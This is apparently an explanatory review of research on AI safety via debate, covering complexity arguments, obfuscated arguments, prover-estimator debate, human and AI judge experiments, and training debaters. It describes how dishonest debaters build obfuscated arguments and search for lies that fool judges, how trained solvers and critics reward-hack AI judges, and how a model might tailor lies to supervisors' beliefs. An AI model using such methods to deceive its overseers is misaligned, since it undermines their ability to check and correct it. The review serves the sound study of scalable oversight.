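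There is also a mathematical argument. Replace the judge with a computer program *H* that can only make quick checks, and let Alice make a statement *x* about a question *q*, to which Bob replies with *y*. If both play perfectly, Alice wins only when some statement survives every possible reply:

∃*x* ∀*y*: *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1

Each additional round lets the same simple judge settle harder questions. With enough rounds, perfect debaters can lead it to the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, which covers problems that need only moderate memory but may take an enormous amount of time. Similarly, a novice who can't evaluate the moves in a professional game of Go can still count the score at the end.

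Irving and colleagues also tested debaters that searched for winning moves by simulating 10,000 continuations of the debate before each move. Two programs saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing its pixels to a judge program, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The judge recognised 59.4% of digits from six random pixels and 88.9% from six pixels chosen in a debate. Accuracy was 74.4% when the liar didn't have to commit to one false digit and won if the judge picked any wrong one.

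The committed liar's wins came largely from a few substitutions, such as passing off a 5 as an 8. Irving and colleagues blame a rule that let debaters reveal only white pixels, so the honest debater couldn't show the black gap that ruled out an 8. With equal search, the honest debater won most games, but the liar could still exploit this rule.

### When equal gains in skill favour the truth

If the central claim is true, the debater arguing for the truth has an advantage when both debaters are equally skilled, but that doesn't imply the advantage grows as both improve. Suppose judges pick the truth in 80% of debates, or odds of 4 to 1, and then both debaters improve. The multipliers in this table are invented.

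| Honest side's improvement multiplies the odds of a right verdict by | Liar's improvement divides them by | New odds | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 6 | 3 | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 3 | 6 | 2 to 1 | 67% |

In the first row, the extra skill helps neither the truth nor the liar. That is already much better than consultancy, where a lone liar who fools 40% of judges has odds of 2 to 3, and tripling those odds raises the share fooled to 67%.

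Accuracy rises only if greater skill helps the honest debater more than the deceiver, as in the second row. The mathematical result implies that this eventually happens as debaters improve, since perfect debaters always lead a reliable judge to the truth. But accuracy could fall for a while before then, and no real debater plays perfectly.

A debate could fall in the last row for several reasons, one being that the liar is the better debater. Irving and colleagues warn that a much stronger debater may tell lies the opponent can't refute. Developers can prevent this mismatch by using the same AI model for both sides. People are harder to match, so some of the New York debates presumably paired a good liar with a weaker opponent.

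The judge may also reject a correct refutation. People often rate an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion, a tendency psychologists call belief bias. Irving and colleagues argue that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' limits matter, but they don't know whether people are above it.

Debaters also need some evidence that neither can fake. They can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the judge never sees the coin. Even with reliable evidence, some questions have no single point that decides the answer. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) contrasts solving a system of equations with choosing between two immigration policies, where a misleading argument may allow a debater to win with a compelling lie.

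Finally, the honest debater has to be able to find the flaw. The mathematical result takes this for granted because it assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

This last assumption failed in debates between people. Around 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano had people debate physics questions with counterintuitive answers, and the liars found effective tricks. *Debate update* describes these tricks and the rules Barnes and Christiano designed in response. Some liars dodged questions, and others made ambiguous statements and chose the convenient meaning later. For AI debaters, the remedy for ambiguity is to save a copy of the debater when it makes a statement. The opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant, and the copy answers without information about which meaning has since become convenient.

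They found no remedy for long arguments that contain a fatal error neither debater can locate, which they call obfuscated arguments. To build one, the liar looks for a supporting claim that is probably true if the liar's answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The liar argues that the claim is true and that it implies the answer, then supports the claim in the same way. After many repetitions, some of the claims are false, but even the liar doesn't know which.

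Suppose an engineer presents a 100-step calculation showing that a bridge can carry trams. Both debaters know from an identical bridge that it can't, so one step must be wrong, but neither knows which. If the opponent challenges a step at random and the judge checks it, the judge finds nothing wrong 99% of the time. An honest 100-step calculation would pass every such check, so passing one is almost no evidence that a calculation is sound. Even checking 50 different steps would miss the error half the time. If the argument instead has ten claims that each rest on ten more, and each of those on another ten, a random path reaches a single flaw at the lowest level only once in 1,000 debates.

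The honest debater can only reply that every step has a small chance of being wrong, and a liar can say the same about an honest calculation.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime without revealing its factors. A liar can claim that it is prime, and argue that it has no factor below some number *X* and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could always tell which one could also factor the number, and no known method factors numbers of that size efficiently. They doubt that this lie would work, because the honest debater could explain that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than factoring it. But for the physics questions, they could always construct obfuscated arguments that they couldn't tell from honest ones.

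Extra skill doesn't necessarily help the honest side here, because a more skilled liar can write a longer argument. The New York result gives little reassurance either, because its questions were about short stories, and a single quotation from the story can often settle such a question. Michael and colleagues suggest watching for obfuscated arguments in future debates on harder questions.

### Letting the opponent be unsure

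*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes rules under which the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, gives an answer and argues for it. The other, the estimator, only states probabilities. A simplified version of the debate runs as follows.

1. The prover states an answer, and the estimator says how likely each possible answer is to be right.
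2. The prover divides the argument into smaller claims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for each of them.
4. The prover picks one claim and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
5. The prover divides that claim in turn, and so on, until a claim is simple enough for a human to judge.

The prover earns points in proportion to the size of the error when the estimator's probability was wrong in the direction the prover named, and loses points when it was wrong in the other direction. Inconsistencies between one round and the next also earn points.

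In the bridge example, the estimator can give every step a 99% chance of being correct. Suppose the prover picks a step and says that 99% is too low. The step is correct 99% of the time, which earns 0.01 points, and wrong 1% of the time, which costs 0.99. The average is

0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0

An argument that won 99% of debates when the opponent had to find the flaw now gains the prover nothing, because the prover doesn't know where the flaw is either.

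An honest prover with a sound 100-step calculation, however, is hardly better off. A dishonest estimator can call the conclusion false and still give each step a 99% chance of being correct, because a single error, which the estimator doesn't have to locate, would invalidate the argument. Each estimate is off by only 0.01, so the prover can gain no more than 0.01 by challenging one.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be stable. An argument has stability *ρ* if, whenever each claim has at most probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion has at most probability *ρε* of being wrong. The bridge calculation has a *ρ* of 100. In their example of a stable argument, two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most studies find this. Reversing that majority would require overturning a quarter of the favourable studies, so *ρ* is only 4.

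With *d* levels of smaller claims, an honest prover is guaranteed an average reward of at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1). For two levels, this minimum is 1/64 if *ρ* is 4 and one in a million if *ρ* is 100, which is far too small to learn from.

The guarantee also requires the honest prover to know the answer to every smaller claim and the human to judge the last one correctly. The estimator must also have access to abilities like the prover's, so the protocol doesn't protect against a liar much more capable than the opponent. The guarantee covers average rewards over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong about any particular one.

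The proof also shows only that a good estimator exists. The procedure that constructs it requires the true answers, so nobody could run it. The bound on the estimator's effort contains a factor of 2^(3*q) for *q* claims per round, or about a billion for ten claims. The estimator in the bridge example avoids this factor because giving every step the same probability takes no effort. Three of the researchers found and corrected an error in the definition of stability in an earlier version of the main theorem.

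The protocol stops a dishonest debater from benefiting, but it doesn't meet Barnes and Christiano's goal of telling honest complicated arguments from dishonest ones. It rejects both kinds when they are unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation, and suggest that debaters could supply computer-checked proofs for mathematical claims, where one wrong step does ruin the argument.

### People judging debates between AI systems

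Three projects have had people judge debates between AI models that researchers had prompted to argue but had not trained to win.

In 2024, a group at New York University wanted a wider gap between debaters and judges than hiding a story from the judges creates. They asked people who couldn't program which of two outputs a piece of code would produce. AI models argued for each answer, and the judges could also search the web. The group ran two small pilots, the first with GPT-4 Turbo and the second with Claude 3 Opus. Each pilot had five judges, ten debates and ten consultancies.

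The models were very bad at lying. For example, one program counted how many sentences in a text began with "I", and the text was "Hello world". The correct answer was 0, but a consultant that had to defend the answer 1 kept appealing to the abstract and metaphorical meaning of the code. Claude refused to help if the instructions hinted at lying, so the researchers had to remove every such hint.

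The group had included consultancy partly to check the deceivers' skill. If a lone liar can't fool a novice, a debate against that liar shows little about debates against skilled liars. Judges did so well in consultancy that the researchers dropped the project, and they didn't count it as evidence for or against debate.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used claims about COVID-19 and climate change, on which many judges already had firm views. Human judges reached 70.1% accuracy, and debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 percentage points. On COVID-19, debate raised accuracy by up to 15.2 points among judges with mainstream beliefs. Sceptical judges also moved towards the truth, but by only 4.7 points.

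Carro and colleagues ran the largest human study of the three, with 507 people. They chose judges so that about half started with a false general belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, but consultancy, in which a judge hears from a lone consultant, didn't help. Judges did no better than chance after a consultancy, so the deceivers were skilled enough by the New York group's check. Consultancy also made the judges more confident.

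The gain from debate is less impressive than it looks. The percentages imply that about 92 people judged a debate alone, so the final 57.6% could easily reflect a true rate anywhere from 47% to 68%. The group also began below 50%, while the consultancy group began at 51.3%. If some judges had forgotten their first answer and guessed at random, that alone would have moved the debate group up towards 50% and left the consultancy group roughly unchanged.

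Combining these judges with others who read a debate before discussing it in groups gives better evidence. After reading, about 61% of these roughly 220 people were right, which is clearly better than chance. Those who were at least 85% confident were right 75% of the time, so they were overconfident but still more reliable than the rest.

### Why accuracy was so far below 84%

The two debate experiments with the highest and lowest accuracy differ in almost everything.

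| | New York debates (2023) | Carro and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after debate | 84% | 57.6% |
| Debaters | People, mostly student debaters | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Where the answer comes from | A story that only the debaters can read | Facts about science and technology |
| Verified quotations | Yes | No shared text to quote |
| Judges before the debate | Undecided | 41.3% right |
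| Can the judge ask questions? | Yes | No |
| Length | Until the judge stops | Three turns of up to 100 words per side |
| Judges' experience | Many sessions, with feedback | One debate |

Hiding the story from the New York judges seems to make their task harder, but it also lets the honest debater settle a point with a verified quotation, much as showing the judge the coin would.

One of the 2026 debates was about whether American policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or had only supported exploratory research. The honest debater can mention that supersonic airliners carried passengers, but the liar can deny it, and the judge has no document that shows who is right.

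Prior beliefs make this harder. Someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will find the false answer more plausible before either side speaks. The New York judges had no opinion about the plot of an obscure story, so the debaters didn't have to talk them out of one. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies missing information, and less when it has to change someone's mind. The smaller gain among sceptics in Rahman and colleagues' experiment fits this explanation.

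We can't tell how much of the 26-point gap comes from each difference. We also can't tell whether Claude Opus 4.5 lies better than a student debater, because its opponent was the same model. An experiment could test this by giving human and AI debaters the same questions and judges.

An AI system trying to deceive its supervisors could choose lies that matched their beliefs and that no available document contradicted. For that kind of deception, 58% may be a better guide than 84%.

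### Several judges instead of one

Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018 that a majority of several judges might do better than one. Carro and colleagues tested this by combining the verdicts of people who had read a debate. A simple majority vote raised accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%. Giving confident judges more weight raised it from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result in the study. These figures come from a reanalysis of existing answers. They cover about 72 group decisions, so the difference between the two kinds of vote could easily be chance.

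Most of the benefit is what simple arithmetic predicts. If three judges are each right 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right with probability

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

or about 65%. If all three fall for the same argument, however, the vote is no better than a single judge. Voting therefore protects against a deceiver who gets lucky with one judge. It does much less against a deceiver who has found an argument that works on most people.

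Human judges who discussed the debate in small groups were no more accurate afterwards, with 63.0% right before the discussion and 62.2% after it. In panels of three identical AI judges, discussion could favour the wrong answer. A lone judge with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer switched to the right one 17.7% of the time. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern. The three-judge difference was small enough to be chance, but panels of seven showed the same reversal more clearly.

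### Do models argue better for what they believe?

An honest debater would have a further advantage if people or models argued less well for claims they didn't believe. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested this with four AI models and 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion. They treated an answer as a model's belief if the model gave it consistently across rewordings of the question. All four models won more debates when they argued for their own view.

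This result seems to support the central claim, but the judge's own opinions could also explain it. The judge was also an AI model, and in debates where both sides spoke at once, it chose the same side of a given dilemma about 85% of the time, whoever was arguing. If the judge shared most of the debaters' opinions, a debater would win more often when defending its own view, even if it argued no better.

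However, in a separate test, GPT-5 compared individual arguments without knowing which matched the writer's view, and it rated those that opposed that view as clearer and more relevant. So the models may have lost because of the side they were on rather than the quality of their arguments. Either way, a model trained to deceive might not have the same handicap.

When the researchers described a judge who was likely to disagree with a model and let the model choose its side, the model often abandoned its own view for the judge's. Debate experiments usually assign sides, so they don't show what happens when a deceiver can choose a position to suit the judge.

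### When a critic helps a weaker judge

In experiments without a hidden text, an opponent helps only some judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied why, using programming and logic problems and five pairings of a strong AI model with a weaker AI judge. One copy of the strong model proposed a solution, and a second copy, the critic, said whether it agreed. The judge saw the whole problem and decided whether the solution was correct.

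Adding a critic improved the verdicts in three of the five pairings, by 7 to 16 points on a scale that weights recognising correct and incorrect solutions equally. Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting wrong answers they would otherwise have accepted. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second adviser who argued for its own solution didn't produce the same benefit.

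The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what it said. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judges did less of their own checking once there was a critic. With one pair of models, the judge had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one, when it mostly summarised what the two sides had said. Neither condition held in these two pairings, so the experiment can't show which matters more.

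Elasky and colleagues let every model argue for the answer it judged correct, so these results concern honest mistakes. A dishonest critic would be dangerous to a judge who repeats criticism without checking it.

The critic's first message provided all of the benefit in these experiments, and later rounds of argument made no measurable difference. In New York, a second round could reveal a line of the story that the judge had never seen. Here the judge had the whole problem from the start, and once the critic had pointed to an error, neither side had much left to reveal.

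## What changes when debaters are trained to win?

Training a model to persuade a judge usually makes the judge's verdicts less reliable if the model argues alone. When the model faces an opponent, verdicts have been more reliable, and in some experiments training made them more accurate. But a trained opponent can also learn to exploit the judge, and the best result so far depended on strict word limits.

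### How search finds a winning lie

Writing many drafts and submitting the one most likely to win is called best-of-*N*. Suppose that one in 100 of the arguments a liar might write would fool the judge. The chance that *N* independent drafts include at least one of these is

1 − 0.99^*N*

| Drafts | Chance that at least one would fool the judge |
|---|---|
| 3 | 3% |
| 16 | 15% |
| 69 | 50% |
| 200 | 87% |

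A model that searches over 200 arguments will probably find one that works, while a person who tries three probably won't, even if the model's average draft is no better than the person's.

The calculation overstates how well the search works, because many of a model's drafts repeat the same idea and so aren't independent. The liar also has to recognise the winning draft before submitting it, which requires predicting the judge's reaction well. This is easy if the judge is a model that can score every draft, and harder if the judge is a person.

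An opponent makes the search less likely to succeed. If the opponent could refute three-quarters of the arguments that would otherwise work, only one draft in 400 would still fool the judge, and a search over 200 drafts would find one 39% of the time. That is far below the 87% without an opponent, but still far above the 3% for a person with three ideas and no opponent.

Unlike search, training changes what the model writes, by making the kinds of argument that won more common. If a winning habit appeared in one draft in 10,000, a search over 200 drafts would find it only 2% of the time. If training doubled the habit's frequency ten times, it would appear in about one draft in ten. Real training isn't this regular, but it can reach strategies that almost nobody would find by trying a few drafts. The New York researchers' worry that their debaters had missed strong dishonest strategies is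 therefore more serious for a trained model.

### When more persuasive debaters helped the judge

The first large experiment on this question used search instead of training. In 2024, Khan and colleagues created 20 debaters of different strengths by combining four language models with different amounts of search and revision. They ran a tournament to give each debater two Elo ratings, the measure of strength used in chess, one for arguing correct answers and one for arguing incorrect answers. Debaters did better when they had the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive debaters. When each debater then argued against a copy of itself, judges were more accurate with the more persuasive debaters.

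In contrast, more search made consultants more convincing mainly when they defended wrong answers, so judges became less accurate. Khan and colleagues suggest that ordinary training had already made the models good at defending correct answers, so they had more room to improve at lying.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

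The accuracy figures in the table are for the most persuasive models. The human results come from 21 judges, whom the researchers selected from 30 after several weeks of practice. Because the researchers tested people only on these models, the evidence that accuracy rises with persuasiveness comes from AI judges. The relationship held even when the judge was a different model from the one that picked the drafts.

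Verified quotations also favoured the truth in this setting. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without them, a dishonest debater could invent another version of the story.

Kenton and colleagues tried a wider range of tasks later that year. Stronger debaters again made judges more accurate, but the improvement was smaller. Judges who saw a debate did better than judges who answered alone when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, but results were mixed when everyone had the same information. Carro and colleagues point out that debate could even reduce accuracy in that study when the judge was much weaker than the debaters, as people would be when supervising a far more capable AI system.

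### Training debaters against each other

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) went beyond search and trained a small open-source model on debates against itself. The judge was a model about as capable as GPT-4, and the questions again came from hidden stories. After training, the debater won 67% of its debates against the average debater in the study and 82.5% against its own earlier version. The judge also became more accurate, probably in part because the stronger debaters quoted more of the story.

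The researchers also trained a consultant, which then convinced the judge 52% of the time, up from 36%. This gain in credibility is averaged over right and wrong answers, so it doesn't show whether the consultant's lies became harder to tell from its truths.

The judge in that experiment seemed to make little use of explicit refutation. It did better after reading two separate consultancies, one for each answer, than after reading only one. Part of the benefit of debate may therefore come simply from hearing both sides. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that training with an opponent has a further benefit, because it makes exploiting the judge's weaknesses less rewarding.

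Without an opposing debater, a model can learn to exploit its judge to an extreme degree. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained models on school mathematics problems, using an AI judge that had no answer key. The share of answers the judge approved rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at 20%, so by the end at least 74 of every 94 approved answers were wrong. Nobody had asked the models to deceive anyone, but they became more convincing because only convincing answers earned a reward.

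### Can an opponent prevent exploitation?

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which Google DeepMind published in August 2026, is the most detailed test of whether an opponent prevents this. Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting errors in the scoring instead of doing the task well. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge replaces the human raters.

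1. A model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash receives a competition-style mathematics problem and writes a solution.
2. The same model, in the role of critic, reads the solution and writes a short criticism.
3. A weaker model judges eight times whether the final answer is correct.
4. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic gets the rest. If six of the eight votes favour the solver, it earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25.
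5. Training improves the model in both roles, while the judge stays the same.

In the comparison condition, the judge saw only the solution. The researchers used the answer key to measure accuracy but not to train either version. They also trained a third model directly on the key to see how much improvement was possible.

| Training signal | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
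| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge and the answer key, a gain of only two percentage points. Later in training, the solver's accuracy fell without a critic even as its reward kept rising, but stayed near its highest level with one. This stability matters more than a slightly higher peak because a developer who has no answer key can't tell when accuracy has started to fall.

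The reported 99.9% probability that debate was better overstates how certain the two-point difference is. The calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, which the researchers acknowledge makes it overconfident. They also compared only four debate runs with three runs of the judge alone.

Without a critic, the solver quickly learned to exploit the judge. One way of influencing the judge appeared in about 90% of the solver's answers 30% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, although nobody had retrained the judge. When the solver trained with a critic, it didn't show the same exploitative habits late in training.

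The solver also learned to exploit the judge more easily than it learned mathematics. When the researchers trained it on only a fifth of the problems, its mathematical skill carried over poorly to new ones, but its ability to convince the judge carried over better. They suggest that a judge's errors are similar from one problem to the next, while mathematical skills are more specific. The New York liars had to invent a new lie for each story, but a model that finds a general weakness in its judge can use it on almost any question.

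### Opponents that exploit the judge

The critic in this experiment received more reward whenever the judge rejected a solution, even if the solution was correct. In most runs its instructions were to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely did, because the reward had overridden the instruction.

Critics without a word limit soon dominated, so *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* concludes that judge exploitation is probably the default outcome of debate training with current models unless developers restrict the players. Limits of 50 to 150 words were enough here, but they could also keep a critic from properly explaining a subtle error.

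A separate test shows why the honest side may struggle. The researchers used the answer key to train critics in two ways. They rewarded one critic for correctly saying whether a solution was right, and it learned to do this well. They rewarded another for getting the judge to reach the right verdict, and it improved only slowly. A model can therefore recognise the truth and still have trouble convincing the judge. In Khan and colleagues' debates, weak arguments from the honest side were the most common cause of wrong verdicts, but in this test the judge may have been the main obstacle.

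The researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before it voted and limiting its answer to 50 words, which made it easier to exploit. Extending the debate by letting the solver reply to the critic then helped, and the final accuracy nearly matched that of the normal judge with a single criticism. But much of what the solver and critic wrote was the kind of persuasion the researchers had hoped to avoid.

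They also told some solvers to give wrong answers. With training, these solvers still became about as accurate as the others, probably because solving a problem was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer. This is encouraging, but the researchers call it a relatively mild test. A model that misleads because it was instructed to may stop more easily than one that has learned the goal of getting a false answer accepted. However, a critic instructed to mislead a weakened judge kept doing so, and the judge often accepted its claims.

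A critic can improve the solver while making the judge worse. The DeepMind paper describes a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), who trained a solver and a critic on easier mathematics problems. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious criticism, and the exploitation got worse as training continued.

These results are compatible because training depends on relative rewards. Suppose the judge at first accepts 60% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones, and a misleading critic reduces these figures to 20% and 10%. The judge still accepts correct solutions at twice the rate of wrong ones, so training still favors correct solutions. But it now rejects four out of five correct solutions. Such a judge might be useful for training a model, but it would be little help to someone deciding whether to trust a particular answer.

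### Does the critic need to be trained?

A simple, untrained critic may provide much of the benefit. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment used search as a less demanding substitute for training. For each question, the group generated 50 solutions, 50 criticisms of each solution and 20 replies to each criticism. With more than 50,000 texts per question, it could calculate what would happen if each player chose from more or fewer drafts.

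On programming problems, choosing the solution that the judge liked best raised the judge's approval but made the solutions less accurate. On visual puzzles, the same method raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points, so seeking a judge's approval isn't always harmful. Adding a critic removed the decline on the programming problems. Letting the critic pick its most effective criticism made almost no further difference, although with only 28 questions the researchers couldn't rule out a small benefit.

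The DeepMind researchers, by contrast, found in preliminary experiments that critics that didn't train alongside the solver did no better than having no critic. The results may differ because choosing from up to 20 drafts puts much less pressure on a critic than a full training run. Over many rounds, a solver could learn which errors an unchanging critic misses. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method can't detect habits that work across many questions, which training would be most likely to reinforce.

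### Random errors and systematic errors

A judge's average accuracy doesn't show how easily a trained deceiver could exploit them. Two judges might each misjudge 10% of claims. One makes mistakes at random, so a liar can't predict them and will get away with about one false claim in ten. The other's mistakes are all about the same kinds of claim, so a liar who discovers which kinds can keep steering the debate towards them and win almost every time.

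Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026), as summarised by Carro and colleagues, argue on theoretical grounds that judges' systematic errors could allow a dishonest debater to win. Judges therefore have to be right about the claims a dishonest debater could lead them to, as well as about typical claims.

Long debates can make this harder because they give a dishonest debater more chances to find a claim the judge will get wrong. If a debate could end on any of 200 smaller claims, and the judge consistently misjudged 1% of such claims, the chance that the judge would get at least one of them wrong would be 87%, as in the search example. An honest opponent would try to steer the debate away from those claims, but might not know which ones they were.

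Voudouris and colleagues propose using juries of different kinds of judges to reduce this risk. An experiment with a few human debaters gives little information about the risk, because judges can have a serious weakness that none of the debaters discovered.

### Would people fall for the same arguments?

Most of the judges in these experiments were AI models, which are easier to exploit than people. A model can score an enormous number of arguments without tiring, and a trick that works on it once will keep working unless someone retrains it, whereas a person might become suspicious after seeing it several times. None of these experiments trained a debater directly on human verdicts.

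In Khan and colleagues' experiment, people were better judges than models in both debate and consultancy. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, debate helped people, but its effect on AI judges varied. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%. That decline could have been due to chance, and the models had much less room to improve than the people, most of whom were wrong at first. Even so, results with one AI judge don't reliably predict how another judge, human or AI, will respond.

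But people have systematic weaknesses of their own. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to read a debate about a detective story and decide which of two suspects was guilty. In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a known bias, such as the tendency to trust longer answers or technical language. Whether that side accused the real culprit or the innocent suspect, the rewriting moved verdicts towards it, by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

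The experiment also provides limited evidence that arguments selected to influence models can influence people. The researchers tested each rewritten debate on six AI judges and kept it only if it changed at least one verdict in the intended direction and none in the other. The debates they kept also affected human judges. But the researchers didn't show people the rejected versions, so we can't tell whether this selection made the arguments more effective with people.

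The experiment also does not show what would happen if both sides used such methods. Only one side in each debate had rewritten arguments, whereas training a model against itself would teach both sides the same habits. The effects might then cancel out, although the debate could become less informative.

The order of speeches seemed to matter even more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side with the true answer spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. However, there were only four stories, and within each story the same side always spoke first, so the 22-point difference could come from the stories rather than the order.

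Developers also might not train debaters on human verdicts, since people are slow and expensive judges. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* suggests that it is more realistic for one generation of models to judge the next. The experiments with AI judges would then be fairly direct evidence about the training itself. It is less certain how well they apply to a person who later checks the trained model's work, because some of the model's habits might work only on AI judges, while others might exploit weaknesses that people share.

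People may be able to resist some of these methods if they notice them. In Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues' study, about 30% of the participants who read a rewritten debate correctly identified the manipulated side. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for other participants. But they answered the question about bias after giving their verdict, so some may have found fault with a side because they had already rejected it.

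## Does training judges help?

Training people to detect lies raises their accuracy by about four percentage points on average. Teaching them how to question a suspect may help more than teaching them what lying looks like, but the most recent evidence comes from a small experiment in which the liars hadn't learned the questioning method. In the New York debates, some judges did much better than others, though luck could explain much of the difference.

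### How large is the gain?

*Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (Hauch, Sporer and colleagues, 2016) combined 30 experiments that compared trained judges with untrained ones. Most judges were students, and training typically lasted half an hour. Training improved overall accuracy by 0.33 standard deviations. In the 11 experiments that reported lies and truths separately, it improved accuracy on lies by 0.42 standard deviations and on truths by only 0.06, which could be chance.

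To turn 0.33 into percentage points, we can multiply it by the typical spread of judges' scores. Judges hardly differ in real ability, so nearly all of that spread is luck, which comes to about 12.5 points on a test of 16 statements:

0.33 × 12.5 ≈ 4

This assumes that the judges were right about half the time and that every test had 16 statements. The tests actually averaged about 20 statements, which would make the gain slightly smaller. On a test of 100 statements, luck would spread the scores by only five points, and the same 0.33 would mean a gain of less than two points.

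Scores for lies alone or truths alone vary more because each covers only half of the test. On eight statements, luck produces a spread of about 17 points. The next table applies the effects to the average accuracy of untrained judges.

| | Untrained | Trained (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Lies recognised | 47% | 54% |
| Truths recognised | 61% | 62% |
| Average | 54% | 58% |

Untrained judges beat guessing by only four points, so training roughly doubles their margin. But trained judges would still be wrong 42% of the time. If 5% of statements were lies, about 7% of the statements that trained judges called lies would actually be lies, compared with 6% for untrained judges.

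Individual experiments also varied widely around the average, from a loss of 8 points to a gain of 18 by the same conversion. Sessions of up to 20 minutes had no effect, while those of more than an hour had an effect of 0.49. Courses that consisted only of a lecture or video didn't help, but those with written instructions did. Hauch and colleagues caution that such features tended to occur together, so it's hard to tell which mattered.

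Two earlier meta-analyses estimated larger effects, of about 0.41 (five points) in 2003 and 0.50 (six points) in 2012. Hauch and colleagues object that both counted some control groups more than once and missed relevant studies. The missing studies seem to be the bigger problem. The 2012 estimate rose slightly, to 0.54, when its author counted each study once, whereas the 13 studies missing from it averaged 0.08. Unpublished experiments also found smaller effects than published ones (0.20 versus 0.37).

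According to the 2003 analysis, most experiments use trivial lies, which may leave few signs to detect, so the experiments could underestimate how much training helps a police officer facing a suspect with a lot to lose. Hauch and colleagues found no clear difference between experiments with motivated and unmotivated liars, but only four of the 30 involved strong motivation.

### More discerning or just more suspicious?

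Training people to detect lies could only make them more suspicious. They would then lose as much accuracy on truths as they gained on lies.

A seven-point gain on lies and a one-point gain on truths is what we'd expect if judges became four points better at recognising both and also three points more suspicious. On these figures, training does improve people's judgment, but suspicion accounts for nearly half of the improvement on lies.

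The pattern depends on what the course teaches. Some courses taught signs of lying and others taught signs of truthfulness.

| What the course taught | Effect on lies | Effect on truths |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of lying (6 experiments) | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| Signs of truthfulness (4 experiments) | 0.25 | 0.78 |

Courses in signs of truthfulness look better, since they improved accuracy on both truths and lies. If they had only made judges more trusting, accuracy on lies would have fallen. But there were only four experiments, and all of them taught people to analyse what a speaker said, so the benefit may come from that rather than from looking for signs of truthfulness.

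There is also direct evidence that training can change people's suspicions without improving their judgment. In two experiments by Masip and colleagues (2009), which Hauch and colleagues describe, people who were taught useless signs of lying called more statements lies, and people who were taught useless signs of truthfulness called more statements true.

Perhaps training works by making people pay attention, in which case the content wouldn't matter. A series of studies published in 2005 tested this by adding a group that received bogus training, with made-up signs of lying. In the first study, the bogus training group was the most accurate, ahead of the group that received real training. The second study didn't replicate this result.

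The researchers then examined their own recordings to find which behaviours distinguished the lies from the truths, and taught those behaviours to new judges. This time real training worked as they had predicted, but it still wasn't much better than bogus training. A supervisor couldn't easily copy this method, because it requires statements from the same deceiver that someone has already sorted into lies and truths.

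Across five experiments with bogus training or feedback, Hauch and colleagues found an average effect of 0.15, or about two points. The effect could be due to chance, and it falls to 0.03 without one unusual experiment. Paying more attention might therefore account for some of the four-point gain, but probably not all of it.

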